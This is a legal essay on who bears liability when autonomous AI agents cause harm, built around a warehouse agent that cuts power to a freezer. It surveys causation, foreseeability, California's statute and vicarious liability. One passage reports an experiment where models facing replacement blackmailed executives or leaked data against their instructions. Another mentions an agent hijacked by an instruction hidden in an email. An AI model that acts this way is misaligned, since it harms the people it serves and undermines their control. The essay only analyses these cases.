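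Kim describes the "autonomous decision-making" of a machine-learning system as automated model fitting. People supply data and choose algorithms, which calculate correlations and probabilities, and the output also depends on the surroundings in which the system runs. She argues that the relationship between input and output is known, objective and deterministic, so AI systems do not cause harm by themselves. She calls the harm "AI-mediated" because it passes from human conduct through the system to the victim.

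In the warehouse case, several decisions that matter to her argument are missing from the sentence "the agent switched off the freezer." Someone at the company connected the agent to the power switches. The energy manager asked only for a lower bill. Nobody gave the agent a list of circuits it must leave alone. Someone also decided that it could act without asking. People at the developer chose which tests the agent had to pass before the firm sold it.

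Kim warns that if lawyers overlook such decisions, legislators may underestimate how far people can prevent harm, and courts may fail to connect human conduct with the output in a particular case. She accepts that this connection can be hard to trace, mainly because many people each contribute a little to the result. She thinks machine freedom, the usual explanation, has little to do with it.

The European Parliament moved toward her view. In 2017 it asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, possibly including "electronic personality" for those that make autonomous decisions. By 2020 it had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems".

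Kim is convincing about what the word "autonomous" can hide, but her technical description does not prove that an agent makes no decisions. One could describe Bosque's injection as the firing of nerve cells, and Lord Bingham would still have called it Bosque's free choice. Even if the agent's process is deterministic, that does not help an energy manager who cannot predict its output.

### The best case for breaking the chain

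A defender of the company could start with that weakness. If an agent receives a general goal, finds several ways to pursue it, compares them and carries one out, it has done much of what we mean by deciding. The law calls a person's act voluntary without examining their brain, so perhaps it should ignore the agent's software too and consider only how the agent behaved and how little anyone else contributed to the act.

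The defender could add that agents sometimes do what their principals have forbidden. The Law Commission describes an experiment in which an AI developer gave 16 advanced models access to email and sensitive information in a simulated business. In some runs, the fictional company told a model it would be replaced, or adopted objectives that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Some models then blackmailed the company's executives or leaked information to its competitors, even though their instructions expressly forbade it. Because these models disregarded their instructions, it sounds odd to call them mere tools of the people who gave those instructions.

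The chain of responsibility can break even if that leaves the victim with nobody to sue, because the test is whether the harm came from an independent cause, regardless of who can pay. The law already accepts this result in other cases. Mrs Lamb could in theory have sued the squatters who wrecked her house, but she probably would have recovered very little.

This argument is serious, but it depends heavily on the word "independent". Squatters enter a house for their own purposes, whereas the freezer agent was looking for savings because the company had told it to. Its choice of circuit was independent of human control when it acted, but the company had given it the goal, the means and the permission to act alone.

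The experiment also helps claimants, even though the models' behaviour may look independent. Once a developer has published such results, it is harder for anyone to argue that an agent's disregard of instructions was unforeseeable. Each further example of this disobedience strengthens the evidence that a careful company would have limited what its agents could do.

The argument that an AI agent's decision was an intervening act can help only a company that was careless but says its carelessness should not count. A careful company has committed no breach, so it does not need the argument.

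A company can sometimes escape liability for harm its agent causes. Suppose the company had sensibly limited which circuits the agent could control, but had carelessly let it read tenants' private letters. The agent reads a remark about a holiday in one letter, wrongly infers that the tenant has moved out, and cuts the power to a room that seems unused, spoiling the vaccines stored there. The usual danger of exposing private letters is that secrets get out, so a court could sensibly reject a claim based on that carelessness alone. But it would probably reach the same result if a caretaker had read the letter and made the same mistake. The company would escape liability because the loss has little to do with the danger its carelessness created, and the agent's autonomy would add almost nothing to that defence.

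### How English lawyers expect the argument to run

The Law Commission anticipates two arguments from defendants: that an "unpredicted output" was an intervening cause, and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. The first is harder to make out. The commission defines an intervening cause as something unconnected with the defendant's conduct, which makes it unjustifiable to hold the defendant responsible for the outcome. Showing that it did not expect the freezer would therefore not be enough for the company. It would have to explain why a step the agent took to carry out the company's instruction was unconnected with that instruction. The second argument avoids this problem, because a result can follow directly from an instruction and still be one that no reasonable person would have foreseen.

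The commission did not predict how a court would respond. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce went further in its statement of 7 July 2026, which covers compensation claims under private law for non-deliberate harms and excludes crimes and intentional damage.

Mishcon de Reya notes that the final text keeps the draft's definition of AI as "technology that is autonomous". If everything the taskforce calls AI is autonomous, the company cannot argue that autonomy alone breaks the chain without accepting that every AI system breaks it. To avoid that conclusion, the company would have to point to some further fact about the system or the event.

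Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's conclusion that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm caused by an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

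Freshfields explains this conclusion by noting that when a human decision breaks the chain, someone is usually legally responsible for that decision, but with an AI system there may be nobody. Autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions than the outputs of ordinary software are, which might seem to favour the company, but the taskforce evidently gave more weight to the policy concern than to this resemblance.

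The taskforce's conclusion that liability is "highly likely" is better understood as a view about causation. Once the tenant has shown that the company was careless, the agent's autonomy is unlikely to prevent the company from being liable. The taskforce cannot have meant that a developer or deployer is liable for almost anything an agent does, because it also said that negligence law governs most of these cases when no contract does. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that one remaining gap concerns harm that occurs even though the decision to deploy the AI was reasonable.

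Lavy also doubted, for a practical reason, that agents will often act with no human behind them. In the real world, he said, there is a user, "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", and in most cases the use of AI, or sometimes the decision not to use it, causes the harm. This is close to Kim's point, but Lavy makes it without denying that the technology is autonomous.

Another lawyer, Mandagere, reads the statement less favourably to claimants. Mandagere reports the comparison with a child but adds that a foundation model's output is inevitably somewhat unpredictable. A court might therefore find the output unforeseeable, or attribute it to a decision by someone or something other than the developer. This reading strengthens the company's plea, especially if the defendant is a developer who knew nothing about the warehouse.

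### When a person misuses the agent

The taskforce is more lenient towards developers and deployers when a human wrongdoer is involved. Freshfields reports its example of a knife manufacturer, which presumably knows that some customers may use its knives to hurt people. The manufacturer is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain. Similarly, somebody who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of it.

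There are two exceptions. The developer or deployer may be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if they could and should have prevented the misuse but did not. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be.

Suppose a former employee with a grudge sends the agent a false message that the freezer is empty, and the agent cuts the power. The company has a much better argument than it had when the agent acted alone, because the former employee acted freely and knew what would happen. The company might still lose if it had let the agent take instructions from anybody who knew the agent's email address. This exception for preventable misuse is close to the reasoning in *Dorset Yacht*, and the agent's involvement hardly affects it.

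The company could escape liability if a vandal used the agent to spoil the vaccines, but would probably have to pay if the agent spoiled them by itself. This is because the vandal is an independent person whom the tenant can sue, while the agent is part of how the company runs the building.

If the tenant was partly at fault, a court may also reduce the damages instead of awarding all or nothing. The final statement says that contributory negligence, the rule that reduced Spencer's damages by a third, can apply to harm from AI. Pinsent Masons quotes the example of a user who fails "to intervene when errors first emerged". A tenant who ignored the freezer's temperature alarm for two days could similarly lose part of the $400,000. Unlike a break in the chain, this reduction can never take away the whole claim.

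### How much weight the statement carries

None of this binds a court. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the taskforce's warning that nobody should rely on the statement "as being relevant to any particular circumstances". Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters had deliberately avoided saying what the law ought to be, and that the law on causation might remain uncertain until courts decide cases on it.

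Judges may nevertheless follow the taskforce's view. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, and Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. This shows that the taskforce can influence courts, but not that it has correctly predicted how they will decide this question. Its view on autonomous acts rests on analogies and policy, and a judge who heard detailed evidence about a particular agent might find the analogies less helpful.

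### California's ban on the defence

Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred one form of the argument that an AI agent's own decision is an intervening act. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section sets no threshold of autonomy. It defines AI as a system that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer from its inputs how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The freezer agent fits this definition in all four settings, so the ban applies in the alone setting, where the company would most like to blame the agent, just as it does when an employee approves every step.

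Before the legislature acted, *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis of the bill, acknowledged that there were no examples of defendants winning with this defence. It cited one failed attempt, from Canada. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

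The Canadian case is a limited precedent for the warehouse. It concerned what an airline had told a customer on its own website, and the tribunal thought it made no difference whether the words came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal did not have to decide whether an agent that had found its own way to pursue a goal could break a chain of causation. The case does show that a company may try to blame its software even over a small sum.

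The committee justified the bill with a concern about incentives similar to Steel's. It argued that the prospect of liability pushes companies to test and monitor their systems, whereas immunity discourages careful planning. The Organization for Social Media Safety, which sponsored the bill with the Children's Advocacy Institute, did not want to wait decades while social media companies tried out the theory that AI, not the company running it, was responsible for harm.

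Technet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They said they understood its aim but feared that judges might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The committee replied that defendants could still present relevant evidence and that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims.

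Subdivision (c) of the enacted section addresses the same three concerns. It allows any *other* affirmative defence (one that the defendant must raise), including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. It also allows evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The committee's summary of the April 2025 bill doesn't mention such a provision, so legislators may well have added it to meet the industry's objection.

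With these exceptions, the company in a California version of the freezer case could still try to show that the freezer would have failed anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the agent's step, or that the electrician and the developer were more at fault. It could not argue that it was cleared of liability simply because the agent acted by itself. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, admitted that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

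The section therefore changes less than its wording may suggest, but it does have a practical effect. It rules out the argument that an agent's decision, like an informed adult's, can relieve the defendant of responsibility merely because the agent made it. That could matter in a court that still uses the Second Restatement's list of considerations, which include whether a third person's act brought about the harm. The company might otherwise have tried to treat the agent as that third person. Defendants lose less under the Third Restatement, because a court would already be comparing the harm with the risks that made their conduct careless.

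The line between the banned argument and the permitted evidence will not always be clear. An engineer might testify that the agent found a method no earlier version had used. The section forbids the company from using this testimony to argue that the agent acted autonomously and should take the blame, but subdivision (c) lets the company use it to show that a reasonable company would not have seen the danger. A judge may have to explain that difference to a jury that has just heard the engineer describe the agent doing something nobody had told it to do.

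## How precisely must the harm have been foreseeable?

Even if the engineer convinces the jury that no earlier version of the agent had used this method, the facilities company still has to show that this matters. It would argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the loss, and the success of that argument would depend largely on how the court describes what happened.

The company told the agent to save electricity and gave it control over a building that contained freezers, so it was easy to foresee that the agent might switch one off. Nobody would have predicted that it would compare forty meters, mistake circuit C14 for a heater left on in an empty room, and cut the circuit at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. Both descriptions could be true of the same event. The tenant's lawyer will prefer the general description because it makes the harm look foreseeable, and the company's lawyer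 will prefer the detailed one for the opposite reason.

English courts have faced this question for decades in applying the remoteness rule, under which a wrongdoer is not liable for harm of a kind that was not foreseeable.

### Oil, paraffin, cyanide and a rotten boat

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil escape into Sydney harbour. It drifted to a wharf where Morts Dock's men were welding, caught fire and did serious damage. The trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also congealed on the slipways, a minor nuisance for which Morts Dock claimed nothing.

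An English decision of 1921, *Re Polemis*, favoured Morts Dock. Stevedores had carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark, ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The charterers had to pay because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness, although nobody could have anticipated the spark. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia and much of the Commonwealth, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). The court thought it unjust to hold a person liable for every direct consequence, however grave, of a slight act of carelessness whose foreseeable result was trivial. Under its own test, a careless person is liable only for the kind of damage a reasonable person would have foreseen. Fire damage was not of that kind, so Morts Dock's negligence claim failed.

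The judges added that it would be equally wrong for a defendant to escape liability for indirect damage if he could reasonably have foreseen the events that led to it. This does not help the facilities company, because it could reasonably have foreseen that an agent might decide to cut a circuit.

Two years later, a Scottish case showed how loosely the damage has to match what was foreseeable. In 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole unattended under a tent, surrounded by burning paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in and took a lamp with them. The lamp fell into the hole, its vapour exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was badly burned. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts dismissed the boy's claim for that reason.

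In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords unanimously allowed the appeal of a boy burned in a paraffin lamp explosion. A boy who plays with such a lamp may well burn himself, and the explosion was only an unusual way for that to happen. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably. It did not matter that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected.

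Under the two cases, the *kind* of harm must be foreseeable, but how it came about and how large it was need not be. If spoiled goods were foreseeable, the company cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent reasoned strangely or that the vaccines were worth $400,000 rather than $4,000.

Lord Reid did allow that a "new and unexpected factor" might sometimes be the real cause of an accident, and within months a factory owner escaped liability on that ground. Somebody at Turner Manufacturing had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. Nobody was alarmed, and two men went over to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including Doughty. Factories had used these covers for more than 20 years. Only experiments after the accident showed that, at that heat, the material released water, which turned to steam and blew the liquid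 out of the bath.

In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), Doughty's lawyer argued that a splash of hot liquid was foreseeable and that the eruption was just a more dramatic splash. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Doughty lost his £150 in damages. Lord Pearce thought it "quite unrealistic" to treat a chemical eruption as a variety of splashing.

The different outcomes in *Hughes* and *Doughty* are better explained by what people knew at the time than by the injuries, since both claimants suffered burns and burns were foreseeable in both places. Everybody knew that a paraffin lamp could burn a child, but not that the cover could make the bath erupt. Lord Justice Diplock pointed out that, given what people then knew, the factory could have put the cover into the bath on purpose without being careless.

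So the company would have to show that everyone reasonably believed its agent was safe, as they had believed of the cover. That seems difficult for software that controls a building's power. It will become more difficult as such harms become known, just as no factory could plausibly call a second eruption unforeseeable after the experiments on the cover.

In the last of the four cases, two courts agreed on the facts of the accident but disagreed about how to describe it. Sutton council left a derelict boat beside a block of flats for over two years. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort*, the boat looked sound but was rotten. Jolley, who was 14, and a friend propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on Jolley and left him paraplegic. The council did not dispute that leaving the boat there was negligent.

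In *Regina v London Borough of Sutton* (1998), the Court of Appeal defined the foreseeable accident narrowly, as a child climbing on the boat and falling through the planks. It treated the boat falling off a jack as a different kind of accident, so Jolley lost his award of £621,710. The House of Lords restored the award in 2000 because it considered the foreseeable risk to be that children would meddle with the boat and hurt themselves. Litigation Letter's *Children's Mischief is Foreseeable* notes the judges' respect for the ingenuity of children, who reliably find dangers that adults have missed.

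Building Law Monthly's *Occupier Liable to Child for Injuries Sustained* takes from the decision that courts should look at the facts in front of them and give less weight to cases that merely resemble them. This may limit the comparison with an AI agent, which is tempting because people also deploy agents for their ability to find methods that nobody has suggested to them. A judge in the freezer case might therefore make little use of the cases about lamps and boats.

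### Choosing a description

None of these cases defines how broad a "kind" of harm is. Any accident can therefore count as foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on whether the kind is defined broadly enough to include it ("something will go wrong") or narrowly enough to exclude it.

One way to decide how precisely the harm must have been foreseeable is to ask which precaution the defendant should have taken and what else that precaution would have prevented. A watchman at the manhole would have kept the boys away from both an ordinary fire and an explosion. Removing the boat would have protected children from both rotten planks and being crushed. In the warehouse, the obvious precaution is a lockout that stops the agent from switching certain circuits. It works whether the agent mistakes the freezer for a heater or misreads a meter, so a court has little reason to care which mistake the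 agent made. This is close to the American Third Restatement's approach, which compares the harm with the risks that made the conduct careless.

The method has a limit. Keeping the oil out of Sydney harbour would have prevented both the mess on the slipways and the fire, but Morts Dock still lost its claim for the fire. The harm itself must also be something that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A reasonable person would clearly foresee that goods in a freezer without power will spoil.

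The company would have a better argument if the agent had sent the tenant's meter readings to electricity suppliers to get a lower price, and a competitor had used them to work out how much vaccine the tenant stored. Carelessly giving an agent control over power switches makes it foreseeable that equipment will stop, but the loss of a business secret is a different kind of harm, much as the fire was in the Sydney case.

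The harm also need not have been likely. According to the summary of the Lords' decision in *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, foreseeability "does not denote a fixed point on the scale of probability". Jolley's injury was not particularly likely, but the council saved nothing by leaving the boat where it was. The Privy Council ruled similarly in a second case over the *Wagon Mound* fire, brought by the owners of two damaged ships. On different evidence, it held the charterers liable because a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small risk of fire and there was no good reason to let the oil escape.

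### The robot and the infant

The Law Commission applies the rule to a household robot that cleans and does minor repairs without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. They followed every applicable standard, and the robot never hurt anyone in a huge number of tests. It then injures an infant while cleaning a home, and nobody can discover why. It may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or it may have determined that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

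The makers would say the injury was unforeseeable. The commission thinks this would be hard to argue, because even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the exact mechanism does not have to be foreseeable. A robot that shares rooms with an infant might hurt the infant for one reason or another. Under the reasoning in *Hughes*, the two explanations are only different ways the same injury could happen.

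Even when the harm was foreseeable, an opaque system may help its makers by making it harder to prove that their fault caused it. Lord Reid insisted in *Hughes* that a claimant must prove that the defendant's fault caused the accident. He contrasted the lamp with an earlier case in which a man carrying a tea urn let it slip, for reasons nobody discovered, and scalded some children. If nobody knows the cause, the court may be unable to rule out an entirely new factor for which the defendant was not to blame.

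The commission also notes that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". If people know that AI systems do surprising things, perhaps every harm the systems cause is reasonably foreseeable, however improbable the particular accident. Foreseeability would then hardly distinguish one case from another, and the taskforce's exception for unforeseeable acts would protect very few defendants.

But even if the injury was foreseeable, the robot's makers could still win, because there was no breach if they took all reasonable precautions. Much of the argument would therefore be about what they did to reduce the risk rather than what they could have predicted. That is probably an improvement, since evidence about tests and safeguards is more informative than a dispute over wording. It is harder on the infant's family, who would have to show what more the makers should have done with a system that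 nobody can fully explain.

### Who should have to foresee what

American courts may consider foreseeability three times in one negligence case, when deciding whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the harm. The judge decides duty, and the jury usually decides breach and proximate cause. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) proposes describing the harm broadly at the duty stage and examining the facts in detail afterwards.

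A developer might end a case before a jury hears it by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. In Abungu's example, a hospital's agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer argues that nobody could have anticipated the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the mistake. That argument could succeed without a trial in states such as New York, where judges look closely at the particular facts when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty.

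Under the proposal, a judge in those states would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it came from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) of the developer's agent. The patient's family would not have to show that this scheduling error was predictable. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had tested the agent properly or that the injury was too unusual for it to be held liable. Little would change in states that already presume a duty, though Abungu would let judges there set the presumption aside only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security.

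Abungu justifies this by arguing that developers chose to build opaque and autonomous systems. They preferred accuracy and commercial success to simpler models that people can inspect, and they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. One objection is that opacity is a property of complex models. Abungu replies that developers still decide to use such models, and that an industry's common practice can be careless. This reply is only partly convincing. A simple decision tree could not do most of what people want from an agent, so choosing a more opaque model is not careless in itself. But a developer who sells a system knowing that it is unpredictable can hardly claim to be surprised by what it does.

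The proposal would not help the tenant, because it covers only personal injury claims against developers. It also leaves part of the original problem in place. Abungu reports that American claims can fail at the proximate cause stage if the harm came about through "an unexpected chain of events", and a developer who lost that argument before the judge could repeat it to the jury. Abungu thinks juries handle such questions fairly. Gabriel Weil, whom Abungu also discusses, would have courts focus on the general risk at the proximate cause stage too, which is closer to the English position after *Hughes*.

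A broad description also leaves open *whose* foresight should count. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that ordinary people should not be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour at all. We can predict other people's behaviour because we share their biology and much of their experience. AI systems can sound human while behaving in ways no human would, so our instincts mislead us. Developers can learn a system's tendencies by studying it, but Rane thinks they currently have little incentive to do so because the knowledge might make them liable, which is the paradox of the title. Rane proposes basing responsibility on what each party knew, or could have found out, about the system's tendencies, and on how responsibly it acted on that knowledge.

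This is a good reason not to blame the energy manager for failing to guess how the agent would interpret the meters, since that takes knowledge of AI. It is a weaker defence for the company, which didn't need that knowledge to see that a freezer warms up without power. The company also knew more than the developer about what was in the building. Rane's argument is strongest where a user would have to understand the system to see any danger, as a parent might have to with the cleaning robot.

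An earlier proposal would rely less on foresight. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), Rachum-Twaig argues that judges will struggle to set a standard of care for machines meant to act in ways their designers did not specify. The article suggests fixed duties, such as monitoring the system, building in an emergency brake, and supporting and patching the software after sale. A designer, operator or user who failed to meet the relevant duties would be presumed negligent. If they met those duties, the claimant would have to prove negligence as usual.

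It is easier to check whether a company met a fixed duty than what a hypothetical person would have foreseen, and companies know in advance what they have to do. In the warehouse, monitoring might have revealed the dead circuit before the vaccines spoiled. But an emergency brake is of little use at two in the morning if nobody knows anything is wrong. A company could monitor its agent, install a brake and update the software, yet never fit the lockout that would have prevented the loss. The tenant would then still face the usual question of what reasonable care required.

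### Was the lockout worth $150?

The best-known method for answering that question comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

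Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of switching off the freezer and spoiling the vaccines. The expected loss is $400,000 ÷ 1,000, or $400 a year. A lockout on the freezer's circuit removes that risk and costs $150 a year. This is less than the expected loss, so the company was careless not to fit one. The company can't excuse itself by saying that it had nothing in the freezer, because we count the tenant's loss as if it were the company's own.

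The calculation also depends on how narrowly the harm is described. Suppose four different mistakes could each lead the agent to cut the circuit, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000. The expected loss from each is only $100, which is less than the lockout costs, so a company that considered them separately would reject the lockout each time. But the lockout prevents all four, so the correct figure is their total, $400. P should therefore be the total chance of all the paths to the harm that the precaution would block, including paths nobody has thought of in detail, rather than the chance of the exact path the agent took.

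The company cannot know that the probability is exactly 1 in 1,000, and it does not need to. The lockout is worth $150 whenever the yearly chance is greater than about 1 in 2,700. Test results or near misses in other buildings might show whether the agent's risk is above that threshold.

Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who objects to the formula because he thinks people should prevent physical injury as far as they reasonably can, even where a comparison of costs and benefits would demand less. His objection is strong in the robot case, because the formula would require somebody to put a price on an infant's injury, but weaker for vaccines with a known replacement cost. English judges also weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of avoiding it, usually without algebra. The Lords reasoned this way when they remarked that Sutton council saved nothing by leaving the boat.

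Courts must make this comparison with the information available before the accident. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, because they exposed other people to the same dangers. In the same way, neither the $400,000 loss nor a year without any loss would prove whether the company had been careful.

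### When the company has done enough

Now suppose the company did fit the lockout. It also asked its tenants which equipment must stay on, tried the agent on a few unimportant circuits first, and arranged for somebody to check the agent's actions every morning. The agent cannot control the freezer's circuit, but one night it turns off a ventilation fan in a storeroom that its records list as empty. Nobody had noticed that warm air from the freezer's motor escapes through that room. The motor overheats and stops, and by morning the vaccines have spoiled.

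The company would probably lose an argument about remoteness. It had foreseen that the agent might spoil a tenant's goods, which is why it bought the lockout, and under *Hughes* it is no defence that the damage happened in an unusual way, through the fan.

The company would win on breach. If the remaining chance of losing the vaccines, by this path or any other, was 1 in 50,000 a year, the expected loss was $8 a year. An employee to watch the agent all night might cost $60,000 a year, and a reasonable company would not spend that much to prevent so small an expected loss. The company might lose on breach if a $5 temperature alarm would have woken somebody in time, and the tenant's lawyer would certainly look for such a precaution. Unless the lawyer finds one, the tenant cannot show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

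Even a company that carelessly left out the lockout might escape liability for this accident. The lockout would have protected the freezer's circuit but done nothing about the fan, so its absence made no difference to the loss.

The careful company would have the same defence if a technician had sensibly switched off the fan. The tenant, or the tenant's insurer, bears the $400,000 loss unless another rule makes the company pay without proof of carelessness.

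## Can a principal be liable without having done anything wrong?

If a technician, rather than the AI agent, had carelessly switched off the freezer, the facilities company would owe the tenant $400,000 even if its managers had trained him well and checked his work every morning.

A principal can be liable without having done anything wrong under vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. In the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), Lord Burrows explained that the employer need not have broken any duty of its own to the victim. The law holds it liable alongside the employee, who did break one. The employee's free choice cannot break the chain of responsibility, because the employer is liable for that choice too. If the same rule covered AI agents, most of the argument about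 intervening acts would be unnecessary.

### Where the job ends

Employers are liable for only some of the wrongs their employees commit. Under the test in *BXB*, the relationship must be employment or something close to it. The wrong must also be so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that a court can fairly treat it as done in the course of the job. An employer is not liable merely because the wrong would never have happened without the job.

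In *Lister and Others v Hesley Hall Ltd* (2001), the House of Lords had to decide whether a company should pay for its employee's deliberate crimes when nobody had proved the company careless. The employee, the warden of a boarding house near Doncaster, sexually abused boys in his care between 1979 and 1982. The victims claimed that the company had been negligent in selecting and controlling him, but the trial judge rejected this claim and they did not appeal against the ruling.

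Under an older test, an employer was liable if the employee had done an authorised act in an unauthorised way, and the Court of Appeal could not describe the warden's abuse of the boys as a way of looking after them. The House of Lords held the company liable because the abuse was "inextricably interwoven" with the warden's duties. Lord Millett stressed that the job had given the warden more than an opportunity to commit the abuse. The school was responsible for the boys' care and had entrusted that responsibility to him.

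Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, had a grudge against his employer after a disciplinary warning in 2013. A few months later, Morrisons asked him to send its payroll data to outside auditors. He did, but he kept a copy, and in early 2014 he posted the details of 99,998 employees online (5RB, *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, 2020). He then sent the file anonymously to three newspapers. Two courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, although the trial judge had found that the company bore no primary responsibility for the leak.

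The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed those decisions in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Morrisons had authorised Skelton to give the data only to the auditors. His job gave him the opportunity to publish it, but he did so to pursue a personal vendetta, not to further his employer's business.

The warden was not serving his employer either, so motive alone cannot explain why the two cases had different outcomes. The warden's job was to keep the boys safe, whereas Skelton's was to deliver a file, which he had done. It also mattered that Skelton was targeting Morrisons itself.

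An American court was more generous to the victim in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968). A Coast Guard ship was under repair in a floating drydock when a drunken seaman, returning from shore leave, turned some wheels on the drydock wall. Judge Friendly recounted that the wheels opened valves that flooded the tanks on one side of the drydock, and the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. Open Casebook's *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (2013) notes that operating the valves had nothing to do with the seaman's duties.

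American courts had usually asked whether an employee meant, at least in part, to serve the employer. The seaman plainly did not, but Friendly held the government liable anyway. In his view, an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities. The crew had to cross the drydock to reach their beds, and some of them would predictably do damage on the way. If the seaman had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would not have had to pay, because any customer might have done that.

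### What "outside the job" would mean for software

The English cases offer some support for treating the freezer agent as an employee. The company benefits from the agent's work, controls it and can stop using it at any time. The agent receives no wages, but neither did the church elder in *BXB*, whose role the UK Supreme Court considered close enough to employment. But the company may rent the agent from a software firm that serves thousands of customers. That resembles the arrangement between Barclays Bank and a doctor who examined its job applicants at his house. Barclays was not vicariously liable for the assaults he allegedly committed during those examinations, because he ran his own business.

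It is harder to say where an AI agent's job would end. Morrisons escaped liability because Skelton had a private motive, but the freezer agent has no grudge against the company and no life outside work. The nearest equivalent to Skelton might be an agent hijacked by a stranger. If the stranger hides an instruction in an email and the agent obeys it, the agent is using the company's switches for the stranger's purposes.

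Employers often can't avoid liability by arguing that anything they prohibited was outside an employee's job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his bus across the path of a rival's, which his employer had expressly forbidden. The employer still had to pay, because the driver had been doing his job, which was to drive the bus and compete for passengers. An agent that cuts a forbidden circuit to save electricity is in much the same position, so the company may be liable even if it says the agent was only allowed to control lights and heaters.

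Friendly's approach would make it even harder for the company to avoid liability. Agents often pursue a goal by means that nobody expected, so odd shortcuts are among the characteristic risks of using them. Almost any accident an agent caused while pursuing its goal would then fall within the scope of its job. If courts extended vicarious liability to agents without adjusting it, companies might have fewer defences for what their software does than for what their staff do.

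### The missing wrongdoer

English courts are unlikely to reach that problem, because vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer who has breached a legal duty, and the taskforce does not accept that an AI system can be one.

American agency law leads to a similar result. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. According to its commentary, a computer program can be neither principal nor agent and is merely an instrument of the person using it, so if it malfunctions unexpectedly, the consequences are the same as for any other instrument. Better software does not obviously undermine this position, because agency in this sense depends on consent and a duty of loyalty, and a program's skill does not give it the capacity to owe duties.

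*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the taskforce's view that an organisation can be vicariously liable for an employee's negligence in using an AI tool. In the approve setting, an employee who clicks "yes" without asking what the circuit feeds may well be negligent, and the company would then have to pay however well it had trained him. In the alone setting, nobody approves the agent's actions, so the only employee whose negligence could matter is one who set the agent up or gave it the instruction. The company's exposure to vicarious liability therefore shrinks as it removes people from the work.

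Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, argues that deployers should be vicariously liable for harm their machines cause in the course of deployment. He worries that existing law treats an unpredictable machine rather like a natural event, leaving a blameless victim to bear the loss. The strict liability rules for explosives and wild animals do not fit, because those activities are unusually dangerous, whereas a machine may be safer than the person it replaces. He proposes a new legal category, the "pure legal agent", for machines whose conduct can make the deployer liable even though they have no legal personality.

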